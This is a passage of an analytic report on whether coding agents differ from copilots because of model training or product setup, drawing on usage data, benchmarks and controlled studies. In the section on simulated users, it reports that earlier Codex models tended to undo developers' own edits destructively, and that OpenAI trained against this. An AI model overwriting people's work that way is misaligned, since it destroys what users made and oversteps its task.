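Specialising GPT-5.2 for Codex added only 0.8 points on one coding test and 1.8 on the other, probably because the general model had already received a lot of training for agent work. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a general reasoning model that it had trained on agentic tasks in software, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use. Comparing a Codex model with a general model from that period is therefore a poor test of how much agent training matters.

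GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13.3 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's engineers also adapted the Codex harness to the new model, so its performance in the finished product reflects changes to both the model and the harness.

The effect of a setting can easily be mistaken for the effect of training, as OpenAI's results on OSWorld-Verified show. This benchmark tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer from screenshots. GPT-5.3-Codex first scored 64.7 percent, then 74.0 percent when OpenAI preserved the full resolution of the screenshots. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 percent. The image setting accounts for about 9 of the roughly 10 points between the first score and GPT-5.4's.

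In 2023, OpenAI shut down an earlier coding model, also named Codex, in favour of general models, according to The Decoder. The GPT-5.4 merger was a similar choice, but this time the general model had to take on the ability to work through long tasks with tools as well as write code.

Some of the agent's behavior also appeared in the chat product. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking begins long answers with an outline of its approach, which OpenAI compares to the one Codex gives when it starts work. The user can redirect the model partway through the answer. The model may have learned to write the outline, or the outline may come from ChatGPT's instructions.

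The specialised weights had already reached copilots, since GitHub offered GPT-5.3-Codex for plain questions from its release in February (GitHub, 2026). The merger made this normal for OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra for both office work and coding, and GitHub added two successors in November. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding*, GPT-6.2 Astra is optimised for advanced coding and terminal work, and GPT-6.2 Sol for complex agentic workflows and code review. Developers who ask either model a question in the editor are using weights trained for agent work, even if the answer involves no tool call.

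Training can therefore matter to the difference between copilots and agents even when they share weights. When two products run on the same merged model, any difference between them must come from outside the weights, so the configuration claim is correct on that point. But the agent may work well only because the company trained those weights for agentic work. The same harness around a model without that training might produce an agent that nobody would trust to work unsupervised.

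### The agents of 2023 as a reverse test

AutoGPT and the other open-source agents of 2023 come closest to that experiment. Quispe and Xu describe them as having "delegation mechanics without delegation capability". The harness gave the model a long task, but the model couldn't sustain the work.

Claude 2 had the best SWE-bench score of that period, 1.96 percent. In the original benchmark, a search program selected some files and the model wrote its fix in one attempt, without running anything. The score was low partly because the model was weak and partly because it had no agent loop, so the result is weaker evidence about loops than it first appears.

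Scores on the human-validated set were already rising in 2024, when GPT-4o reached 33 percent in August and Claude 3.5 reached 49 percent in October. Reasoning models, to which Robbes and colleagues attribute the rise of agents, can't explain the whole increase because they arrived in late 2024, after the GPT-4o result. Harnesses also improved. SWE-agent, released in spring 2024, gave models an interface designed for them rather than for people.

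Better base models also made agent training more effective. In the formula above, an attempt changes the weights only if its score differs from the average, so a task has no effect when every attempt fails. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time and makes eight attempts at each task, all eight fail on 0.98⁸ ≈ 85 percent of tasks. At a success rate of 49 percent, more than 99 percent of tasks have both successes and failures. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. Still, a company could get far more from reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a model from late 2024 than with one from 2023.

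This history counts against the label claim, since the earlier programs had the label and ran in a loop but did not perform well. It is weaker evidence against the configuration claim, which covers only competent models. Vendors have little reason to run the decisive test described earlier, because they would have to build a strong current model without agent training.

### Training a model to ask

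So far, the trained habits have mostly helped a model keep working on its own. Post-training can also teach it to work with a person, and asking a question is the simplest example.

Suppose the discount issue doesn't specify whether a delivery charge counts towards the $20. The model judges that the shop most likely excludes it, with probability 0.7. If it guesses, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks and gets an answer, it scores 1 minus a cost c for the interruption. Reinforcement learning then favours asking when

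1 − c > 0.7, that is, when c < 0.3.

The training environment and reward a company chooses affect the model's weights, including how readily it asks questions instead of guessing. If nobody in the environment can answer, asking a question earns no reward and guessing always scores better. A model trained only in such environments would probably ask too few questions when working with a real developer. Adding a simulated user who answers, or a grader that directly rewards well-judged questions, would change this.

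Anthropic rewards Claude for pausing in ambiguous situations, and in Claude Code it stops more often on complex tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, it reported that early testers were happier with the model because it understood their intentions better and made more progress per turn, "with fewer clarifying questions". Given a vague request for a website, the model also supplies more features and sensible defaults than GPT-5.2-Codex did.

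The evidence for the finding is thin. GPT-5.3-Codex itself wrote the simple text-matching rules that counted clarifications, progress and users' reactions in the session logs. A fall in questions could mean that the model understood users better, or that it guessed more often without users noticing. To tell which, OpenAI would have to measure how often the model asks when a task is ambiguous and how often it asks when the answer is already clear.

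If Anthropic and OpenAI train different tendencies, a developer using the same harness and permissions would make more decisions with one company's model than with the other's, which would count against the configuration claim. The companies' descriptions make this plausible, but a proper test would give both models the same ambiguous tasks in the same harness.

#### Simulated users

OpenAI has also trained an agent to work on a project alongside a person. Suppose the developer corrects a comment in `invoices.py` while an agent is editing the file. The agent may treat the unexpected change as a mistake and restore the old version, erasing her correction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits.

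To correct this, OpenAI added a simulated user to GPT-5.2-Codex's reinforcement learning. This user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model received a reward if it didn't undo them. A harness could provide some of the same protection by saving every version of a file. But the harness would have to recognise which edits were the developer's, and the agent could still waste time undoing them.

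CollabLLM, a training method that Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, changes a model's weights to make it more collaborative in conversation. Ordinary chat training scores each reply separately, which favours an immediate answer over a useful question. CollabLLM uses simulated users to continue the conversation after a reply, then scores the reply on both the finished task and the user's effort. Wu and colleagues reported better results than their baselines in writing, coding and mathematics, and people in their user study were more satisfied and spent less time. However, the researchers tested it on conversations, so the results don't show how the same training would affect an agent working unattended.

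### Whether one style costs the other

Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to think that collaboration and performance can improve together, at least in conversation. GPT-5-Codex's token use similarly suggests that one model can adjust its pace to the task, since it was brief on small requests and kept working on large ones.

The merger provides a rougher test. GPT-5.4 scored 2.2 points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, 0.9 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro and 12.1 points higher on GDPval. If generality made the model worse at coding, the effect was small. Chat answers don't seem to have become worse either. On prompts where users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.4 was a newer and generally stronger model, so general progress could hide a modest loss in coding or chat.

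OpenAI was more cautious about its specialised models. It didn't intend codex-1, GPT-5-Codex or GPT-5.2-Codex for general chat, although it acknowledged that codex-1 could hold a conversation. Coding training may have made the models worse at chat, or OpenAI may just have seen no need to offer them for chat when it already had general models.

A chat habit can also hinder an agent. In METR's tests, for example, GPT-5 ended unattended runs by offering to do more. In a background task, such an offer can leave work unfinished until the developer returns. A model trained on both kinds of work has to learn to recognise which situation it is in, and it can tell only from what the harness puts in its context.

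Slower replies are the one drawback that vendors have clearly had to accept. OpenAI built the smaller model for Codex CLI because developers at a terminal wanted quick replies, and ChatGPT still has a separate line of Instant models. Reinforcement learning can teach a large model to write less on easy requests, but each token still takes longer than it would with a smaller model.

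## What people delegate to the same model in chat and in a coding agent

A model may be able to both answer quickly and work for hours, but people decide which tasks to give it. If developers take short questions to a chat panel and whole projects to an agent, the two products will look different even when their weights are identical. Usage records show how people divide their work between them.

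Anthropic publishes such records in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. An early comparison by Anthropic (2025) covered 500,000 coding-related interactions in Claude's chat app and in Claude Code, which was then new. Anthropic counted an interaction as automation if Claude performed the task directly, and as augmentation if Claude and the person collaborated. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, 79 percent of the Claude Code conversations were automation, compared with 49 percent of those in the chat app.

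Looking only at coding made the comparison fairer, since many people use the chat app for recipes or medical questions. But the two categories are crude. Anthropic's definition of automation includes feedback loops, in which a person asks for an edit, reviews the result and asks for another. It therefore puts a developer who spends an afternoon doing this in the same category as one who types a single instruction and leaves.

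### Rating autonomy from 1 to 5

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced a finer measure. Claude answers a set of questions about each anonymised transcript, including how much autonomy the user gave the AI, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index used this rating to compare Claude Code with the company's other products.

The rating mostly reflects how much Claude has to decide. Calculations and translations score low because the request largely determines the answer, while apps, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many possibilities. The rating is narrower than autonomy as defined earlier. An agent that translated a thousand pages overnight without supervision might still get a low score.

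A separate classifier labels the main output of each conversation, which Anthropic calls the artifact, using more than 30 categories. It found an artifact in 93 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. The most common were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. With these labels, Anthropic can compare, for example, scripts written in chat with scripts written in Claude Code.

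Anthropic counts chat and Cowork together on the chat side of the comparison, and Cowork is an agent, so the measured difference is probably too small. If a fifth of those conversations came from Cowork and had the same average autonomy as Claude Code, a measured gap of 0.37 would mean a gap of 0.46 between Claude Code and chat alone. The proportion of Cowork conversations may also have changed since the report, because Anthropic made Cowork available on phones and the web in July (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*).

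### The same kinds of output, with more left to Claude

Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of the 31 output types that Anthropic compared. If a coin toss decided the direction of each difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 10,000 tries. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets and averaged 0.37 points across all conversations.

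A gap of 0.37 would result if 37 of every 100 conversations moved up one level. It is large compared with recent changes over time. Notes on the March edition in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) give average autonomy as 3.38 in one sample and 3.41 in the next. However, an average treats every step on the scale as equal, and there is no reason to think the step up from "none" is the same size as the step up to "extreme".

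Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of the gap to people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code, and a third to the different mix of outputs. The main text doesn't give the method, but a standard way to make this split is

gap = Σ s̄ₖ(aₖ,code − aₖ,chat) + Σ āₖ(sₖ,code − sₖ,chat).

Here sₖ is the share of conversations that produce output type k, and aₖ is their average autonomy. A bar marks an average across the two products. The first sum measures differences within each output type, and the second measures the difference in the mix of output types.

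An invented example with two types of output shows how this works. "Chat" includes Cowork, as in Anthropic's data.

| Output | Share in chat | Autonomy in chat | Share in Claude Code | Autonomy in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 70% | 3.00 | 58% | 3.25 |
| Apps | 30% | 4.00 | 42% | 4.25 |
| All conversations | 100% | 3.30 | 100% | 3.67 |

Each type of output scores 0.25 points higher in Claude Code. Claude Code also produces more apps, which score a point higher than explanations in either product, and this adds 0.12 points. The total gap is 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it comes from differences within each type.

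If Anthropic made the split this way, "the same tasks" means only the same type of output. A script in chat might be ten lines that rename some files, while a script in Claude Code might process a company's entire sales history. The larger job leaves more for Claude to decide, even if both users delegate in the same way. Differences in size or difficulty would count towards the two-thirds, so fuller delegation may account for less than that.

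#### Blog posts

Anthropic uses blog posts and articles as its main example because the requests are similar in both products. The median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

This is the most striking result in the comparison, and it doesn't depend on Claude's rating of autonomy. But a count of prompts misses some of the human's work. Claude Code can save a draft as a file, and the writer's own edits to that file don't appear as prompts. It can also read notes and style rules she wrote before the session, which a chat user might have to supply over several messages.

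Some of the single prompts may also come from scripts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate study of Claude Code, excludes "headless" runs, which have only one prompt and include the unattended, scripted runs described earlier. The typical session in that study had about four turns. The main text of the Economic Index doesn't specify whether its Claude Code sessions include headless runs. If they do, the median blog post could have come from a program that publishes articles on a schedule. That would still be delegation, but it would be weak evidence of how an ordinary writer behaves when she switches products.

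### Comparing conversations that used Sonnet

Claude Code users also used Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models, more often. It accounted for 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. If people trust Opus with more decisions, the difference in models would explain some of the gap in delegation.

Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model. Among those using Sonnet, a cheaper line of models, autonomy was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in chat. Anthropic concludes that the product is "likely more important than the underlying model".

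Whether that is right depends on what "more important" means. The Sonnet gap is 70 percent as large as the overall gap, so the product does seem to account for most of it. But this doesn't show that changing the product has a larger effect than changing the model. Suppose Claude Code adds 0.26 points whichever model it runs, and Opus adds d points over the other models in either product. The overall gap is then

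0.26 + (0.54 − 0.10)d = 0.37,

which gives d = 0.25. Under these assumptions, switching to Opus raises autonomy by almost as much as switching to Claude Code. The product contributes more to the overall gap only because every Claude Code session involves a different product, while just 44 more sessions in every 100 involve Opus.

Neither figure isolates a causal effect. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic's March study found that people chose models according to the complexity of the task, so part of the 0.25 may come from people giving Opus harder tasks. The product gap could also be different for Opus, which would change the result of the calculation.

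"Sonnet" may also cover more than one set of weights. The March study grouped models into three classes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the main text of the June report doesn't specify which versions of Sonnet it compared. GitHub was offering both Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 that spring. If Claude Code users had moved to the newer version sooner, the 0.26 points would include a difference between models. The comparison is close to a fixed-weights one, but it would need an exact model version and matching reasoning effort to qualify.

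Part of the Sonnet gap also appears to come from differences in what people asked for. If the mix of outputs explains a third of this gap too, about 0.17 points remain when the model line and type of output are the same. That is less than half of the 0.37 in the overall comparison, but in the same direction.

### Differences between the users

People choose whether to open the chat app or Claude Code, and those who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code. The June report includes some evidence of this. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a sample of each person's Claude sessions. People with a larger share of their sessions in Claude Code also thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this by using the agent, or chosen the agent because they already believed it.

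The survey also found that, compared with men in similar occupations, women's sessions were 6.3 percentage points less likely to be in Claude Code and 7.3 points less likely to be automated. Using Claude Code less probably explains only about 2 of those 7.3 points, given the 30-point difference in automation between Claude Code and chat that Anthropic found in 2025. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how people use Claude rather than which product they choose. Women made up only 12 percent of the linked sample, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

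Users also choose different products for different tasks. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35 percent of use in February but was increasingly moving from the chat app to Anthropic's API, where Claude Code accounts for a growing share. If developers move their large projects first, the coding left in chat will increasingly be small questions. The gap in autonomy could then grow even if the model, the harness and the way each developer would handle a given job stayed the same.

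Anthropic could remove some of these differences by comparing each person's chat conversations with the same person's Claude Code sessions. Its survey sample already covers both products. But developers would still choose which tasks to take to each product, so only an experiment that assigns the product can fully separate its effect from their choice.

Framing might cause some of the gap. A person may hand over more work simply because Anthropic calls Claude Code an agent, even if she could have done the same task in chat. The label claim would then be wrong, because the name itself would be changing how people use the product. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same software under different names and counting the decisions each group leaves to the model.

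#### A model as the judge

Another weakness is that Claude produces the ratings. A Claude Code transcript contains file searches, edits and test results, while a chat transcript may contain only messages. Claude might rate the first as more autonomous because it looks like an agent's work, even if the user made the same decisions in both. This bias could raise scores for nearly every type of output, so the 26 out of 31 result doesn't rule it out.

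Across output types in chat and Cowork, average autonomy rises with the median number of tokens (a correlation of 0.68). This could mean that work requiring more judgement takes more computation, or that the rater gives higher scores to longer conversations. Researchers could check this by rewriting sessions from both products in a common format that shows only the decisions and who made them, then having people and models rate them. The difference in prompts for blog posts suggests that the gap between the two products isn't entirely an effect of the rating.

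### Who plans and who executes

A single autonomy score also doesn't show whether a user left the goal or the details to Claude. Anthropic's study of expertise separates the two, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and recorded whether Claude or the user made it. Planning decisions determine what to do, which approach to take and when the work is finished. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

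On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. In the discount example, the developer would typically decide that a $20 order qualifies for the discount and that the invoice must match the price. Claude would decide where to look for the rule and how to rewrite the comparison.

The overall division depends on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. If there is one execution decision for every planning decision, the user makes 45 percent of them all. If there are four, she makes only 30 percent:

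(0.7 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.3.

Such a count also weights naming a variable the same as deciding to charge customers less. The developer may make fewer than half of the decisions but still determine nearly everything that matters to the shop.

Claude takes more actions per prompt when users delegate planning to it. It averaged around 10 actions per prompt overall, about 8 when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions. The earlier figures on turn length and automatic approval don't measure who planned the work.

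The study has no chat group, so it can't show whether chat users delegate less of the planning. It also leaves out headless runs and use through other companies' editors. Nobody is there to make decisions during many headless runs, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all Claude Code use than these figures suggest.

#### Using an agent for questions

People don't always use Claude Code to build something. In 14 percent of sessions, the main activity was planning a change or understanding an existing system, which a developer might also do in a chat panel. Another 13 percent produced data analysis or prose. Writing, fixing and testing code, together with managing other agents, made up 56 percent, and running or configuring software 17 percent.

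The mix of tasks also changed quickly. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent. Comparisons of chat and Claude Code made six months apart may therefore cover different tasks, which is another reason not to treat 0.37 points as a fixed property of the two products.

#### Experts delegate more

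How much a person delegates also varies widely within Claude Code. The study rated each user's apparent expertise in the task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a novice. In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words from Claude, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

Much of this difference comes from the work experts bring. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-level scale was associated with 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from bottom to top, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with about 140 percent more in the raw figures. The remaining difference suggests that two people using the same product and similar models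 can give Claude quite different amounts of independent work.

Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved her goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions with similar work, 15 percent of novice sessions were verified successes, compared with 28 to 33 percent of those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent of users at other levels. Anthropic rated expertise and judged success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert than she was.

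## The same tasks done with a copilot and with an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the first controlled comparison of a copilot and a coding agent in which the researchers, rather than the developers, chose the product for each task.

Chen and colleagues recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Three-quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. In random order, each participant spent 40 minutes on a task with Copilot and 40 minutes on a similar task with OpenHands, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and browse the web. Some participants fixed a bug in a large project, some added a feature (such as a dark mode for a plotting library), and some collected data from the web and analysed it.

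| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's time on correctly completed tasks | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time on those tasks, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The first row represents 5 correct solutions versus 12 among the 20 participants. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its size is uncertain. The 95 percent interval is about 6 to 64 percentage points if the two conditions are treated as separate samples.

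The two rows on time measure different things. With Copilot, the whole session counted as the participant's time. With OpenHands, only the time from when the agent stopped until it started again counted, while the participant read the results and wrote another request. The agent halved the time participants spent but didn't finish the tasks any sooner. This helps only if participants can do other work while the agent runs, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". The averages also cover different tasks, because nobody completed the data analysis tasks correctly with Copilot and its average excludes them.

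Much of the saved effort came from routine steps, most of which OpenHands did without being asked. Copilot users had to install the right version of Python and the packages each project needed, which took one of them about eight minutes. They also ran the code themselves and pasted errors into the chat.

In a survey afterwards, participants reported less mental effort with OpenHands and said it let them do things they couldn't have done before. They didn't report being significantly faster or more satisfied. Fifty-five percent said they understood Copilot's output better, though this result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). One participant was surprised when OpenHands created ten files with more than a thousand lines each. Overall, participants preferred to keep using Copilot, perhaps partly because they already knew it.

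### How much the choice of model could explain

The main weakness of this experiment as a comparison of products is that the model also varied. OpenHands always ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Copilot users could choose GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini for chat. Chen and colleagues considered these models similarly proficient. Their appendix breaks the results down by task, programming experience, how often participants used Copilot and which product came first, but not by model.

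If the model explained the whole gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have to succeed 60 percent of the time in Copilot as well. The overall success rate in Copilot was only 25 percent, so at most about 42 percent of participants could have chosen that model there (0.25 / 0.6), even if everyone who chose another model failed. That combination is unlikely, but with so few participants, the model could still account for a large part of the gap.

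Some participants in the copilot condition may have used an agent, because Copilot's chat panel already had an agent mode. Participants always ran the code themselves when they used Copilot, which suggests that few relied on agent mode. If some did, the experiment understates the gap between an agent and plain chat.

The result is harder to generalise because Chen and colleagues took the bug fixes and data questions from benchmarks, choosing ones that OpenHands had failed to solve alone. Participants often succeeded with OpenHands, which suggests that they contributed something the agent lacked. But an agent that fails a task once may pass it on a second attempt, so some of the success could be luck. Three of the four authors worked for All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. The study is a good first measurement, and it is about a year and a half old.

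### Developers with AI, and AI without developers

In 2025, METR ran one study that gave developers AI tools and another that gave a model similar work to do without human help. Both used models that are now several generations old, so the studies are useful here mainly for their designs.

The first, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

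The second study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on them alone in a ReAct harness, without seeing the tests the original developers wrote. METR excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

| | Developer trial | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 16 experienced developers, with or without AI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
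| Main tools | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | ReAct harness |
| Tasks | 246 | 18 |
| Speed | 19% slower with AI | Estimated 42 minutes of human repair per pull request |
| Passed the original tests | Not the outcome measured | 38% (±19 points) |
| Ready to merge as written | Not the outcome measured | 0 of 15 reviewed |

The agent often wrote code that worked but wasn't finished. Of the 15 pull requests that METR reviewed by hand, 4 had passed the original tests. All 4 lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. These projects have strict standards, so the same code might be acceptable elsewhere. METR also used a basic harness and doesn't consider the result the best the model could do.

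METR suggests that this unfinished work helps explain why AI slowed the developers down, but repair time alone would not explain the slowdown. The original developers had needed 78 minutes per issue on average. If repairing the agent's work takes 42 minutes, handing over the issue and then repairing the result should save 36 minutes. For the issue to take 19 percent longer than 78 minutes, the developer would have to spend about 50 minutes on everything else, such as writing prompts, waiting and reading the agent's code.

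The repair estimates may be too low because METR's reviewers could see the finished human solution, and they describe their figures as very rough. Developers in the trial may also have used AI for parts of tasks rather than handing over whole issues. Either way, a model's score when it works alone doesn't predict how much time a developer will save by using it.

#### The 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up but considers the estimates unreliable.

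The experiment had become harder to run because people didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them unaided. One had avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The missing tasks and developers are likely to be those with the most to gain from AI, so the figures probably understate the benefit.

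Agents also made task time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once, and couldn't easily report how long each task had taken. A copilot needs a person's attention throughout, so the time she spends on a task is a reasonable measure. For a background agent, researchers have to decide whether to count the person's time, as Chen and colleagues did in their main comparison, or the time until the work is finished.

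### Switching one model between solo and shared work

A more direct test keeps the model and the task the same and changes only whether a user is involved. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for technical support at a phone company. A customer reports that her mobile data doesn't work. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on her phone. A second model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

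In the shared mode, the agent controls the company's tools and has to persuade the customer to take the right actions on their phone. In the solo mode, the agent receives a written ticket and controls both the tools and the phone.

The same models did worse when they had to work through the customer. Success rates fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1, to 34 percent, and by 25 points for o4-mini, to 42 percent. Mistakes by the simulated customer account for little of this drop, since reviewers found that such mistakes made the task impossible in only 3 of 50 conversations.

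Although the setting is customer support, the shared mode resembles a chat panel without tools, where the developer has to run the tests. The drop is therefore some evidence that a copilot can perform worse than an agent with identical weights simply because every action has to go through a conversation. But the solo mode also gives the agent a summary of the problem and a definition of success, which it otherwise has to get from the customer, so part of the drop may come from lacking this information rather than from sharing control.

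The label claim can't account for a drop this large, but the configuration claim can, since only the setup around the model changed. With 114 tasks, the 7-point difference between the two models' drops could easily be chance, so it isn't strong evidence that the effect depends on the weights.

#### A user who can help

The simulated customer in τ²-Bench is designed to know less than the agent. A skilled person can instead raise a model's success rate. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL on tasks in Visual Studio Code, first alone and then with a person who could take over when something went wrong. On the benchmark's second-level tasks, human takeover raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate from 6.7 to 66.7 percent and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. There may have been as few as 15 of these tasks, since solving 1 alone and 10 with help would give the same percentages.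 Human takeover also helped GPT-5, the stronger model, but not as much.

These gains come from the person and the model together, because the person did some of the work. *ProSoftArena* also tested letting the model decide when to ask for help, but this improved results much less because the models rarely asked. Coding agents in real use also seem to ask rarely. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that they stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3 percent of turns. Having a person present is therefore of limited use if the product relies on the model to involve her.

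*CentaurEval* (2025) compares Copilot's agent mode running without human input, people working alone, and people working with the agent. This comparison can show whether people and the agent do better together than either does alone, which neither τ²-Bench nor *ProSoftArena* can show. The participants were computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, so they probably supervised the agent better than the newcomers in Chen and colleagues' experiment would have.

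#### Simulated developers

Human studies are expensive, and *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that researchers too often respond by leaving people out. It proposes simulated users as one solution. In a benchmark with simulated users, one model plays the developer and gives requirements to another model over several messages.

The results can depend on who plays the developer. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) ran two coding agents with two different simulated users:

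| Coding agent | Solved with Opus 4.7 as the user | Solved with GPT-5.5 as the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% |

The two agents swap ranks between the first column and the second. When GPT-5.5 played the user, it revealed its requirements more gradually, which led to nearly twice as many exchanges. *SWE-INTERACT* credits this with improving the agents' final work, but only Opus 4.8 improved. All four percentages fit a set of 75 tasks. In a set that size, Opus 4.8's 8-point gain would be 6 tasks, so the reversal could be chance. Even so, researchers who report how well a model works "with a user" should specify which user.

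*SWE-Together* (2026) tries to make the simulation more realistic by rebuilding tasks from real coding sessions. Human reviewers couldn't reliably tell its simulated conversations from real ones. It also counts how often the user has to correct the agent, and better agents needed fewer corrections. This count helps compare products, because two agents may finish the same work while needing very different amounts of the user's attention. But the simulated user can't interrupt the agent while it works or edit a file herself. Developers can do both with an interactive agent, so the benchmark omits much of what distinguishes interactive agents from background agents.

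### When the agent became the default in Cursor

In 2025 Cursor made its agent the default mode, which provided a natural test of what happens when a company changes the product its developers use every day. Experiments of 40 minutes can't show this. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the effects, and *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarised the results on Cursor's own website.

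Sarkar compared organisations that had used Cursor before the agent's release with organisations that weren't using Cursor during the study. If r is the number of pull requests merged per week, the estimated effect is roughly

(r_after / r_before in Cursor organisations) ÷ (r_after / r_before in the others) − 1.

The result was 39 percent. Dividing by the change in the other organisations removes trends that affected all the organisations, such as a seasonal rise in work. The average size of a merged pull request didn't change significantly, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed didn't change significantly either.

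The timing is the strongest part of this design, because Cursor changed the default for everyone and the comparison doesn't depend on which developers chose to try the agent. Still, developers could switch back, so the result measures the effect of making the agent the default, not of using it. The comparison also doesn't hold the weights fixed, and the 39 percent includes the effects of any better models or other features Cursor added in the same months. Although the wider study covered tens of thousands of users, LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reports that this estimate came from a small sample of 24 organisations using Cursor.

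Reversals are also a narrow measure of quality. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor worked faster in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. The two findings are compatible, because a team can keep a change even if it makes later changes harder.

#### From autocomplete to background agents on GitHub

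Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared three generations of AI coding tools using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Adopting autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent when developers also adopted interactive agents, and 180 percent with background agents.

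These totals are cumulative, so each tool's contribution is the increase over the previous total. Adding interactive agents to autocomplete raised commits by about 71 percent (2.4 ÷ 1.4), and adding background agents raised them by another 17 percent (2.8 ÷ 2.4). On this measure, most of the gain from agents came from the ones developers worked alongside. That fits the earlier observation that interactive and background agents can run the same loop. But background agents were newer, and developers may still have been learning what to assign to them.

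The extra commits led to far less finished software. The total increase was 50 percent for the number of projects a developer worked on and 30 percent for releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review:

Y = [½Xᵖ + ½Hᵖ]^(1/p), with 1/(1 − p) = 0.25.

Here X is the code that arrives, H is human effort and Y is what gets through. The equal weights of one half are for illustration. The paper estimates an elasticity of 0.25, which gives p = −3 and means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If X doubles while H stays the same, Y rises by only 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26 percent at that stage. An agent may therefore look much better than a copilot in a study that counts commits, but only slightly better in one that counts releases.

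This study can't separate the effects of the tools from those of their models either. The estimated effects rose around major model launches, which suggests that some of the apparent difference between product generations came from better models.

### The product, the person or both

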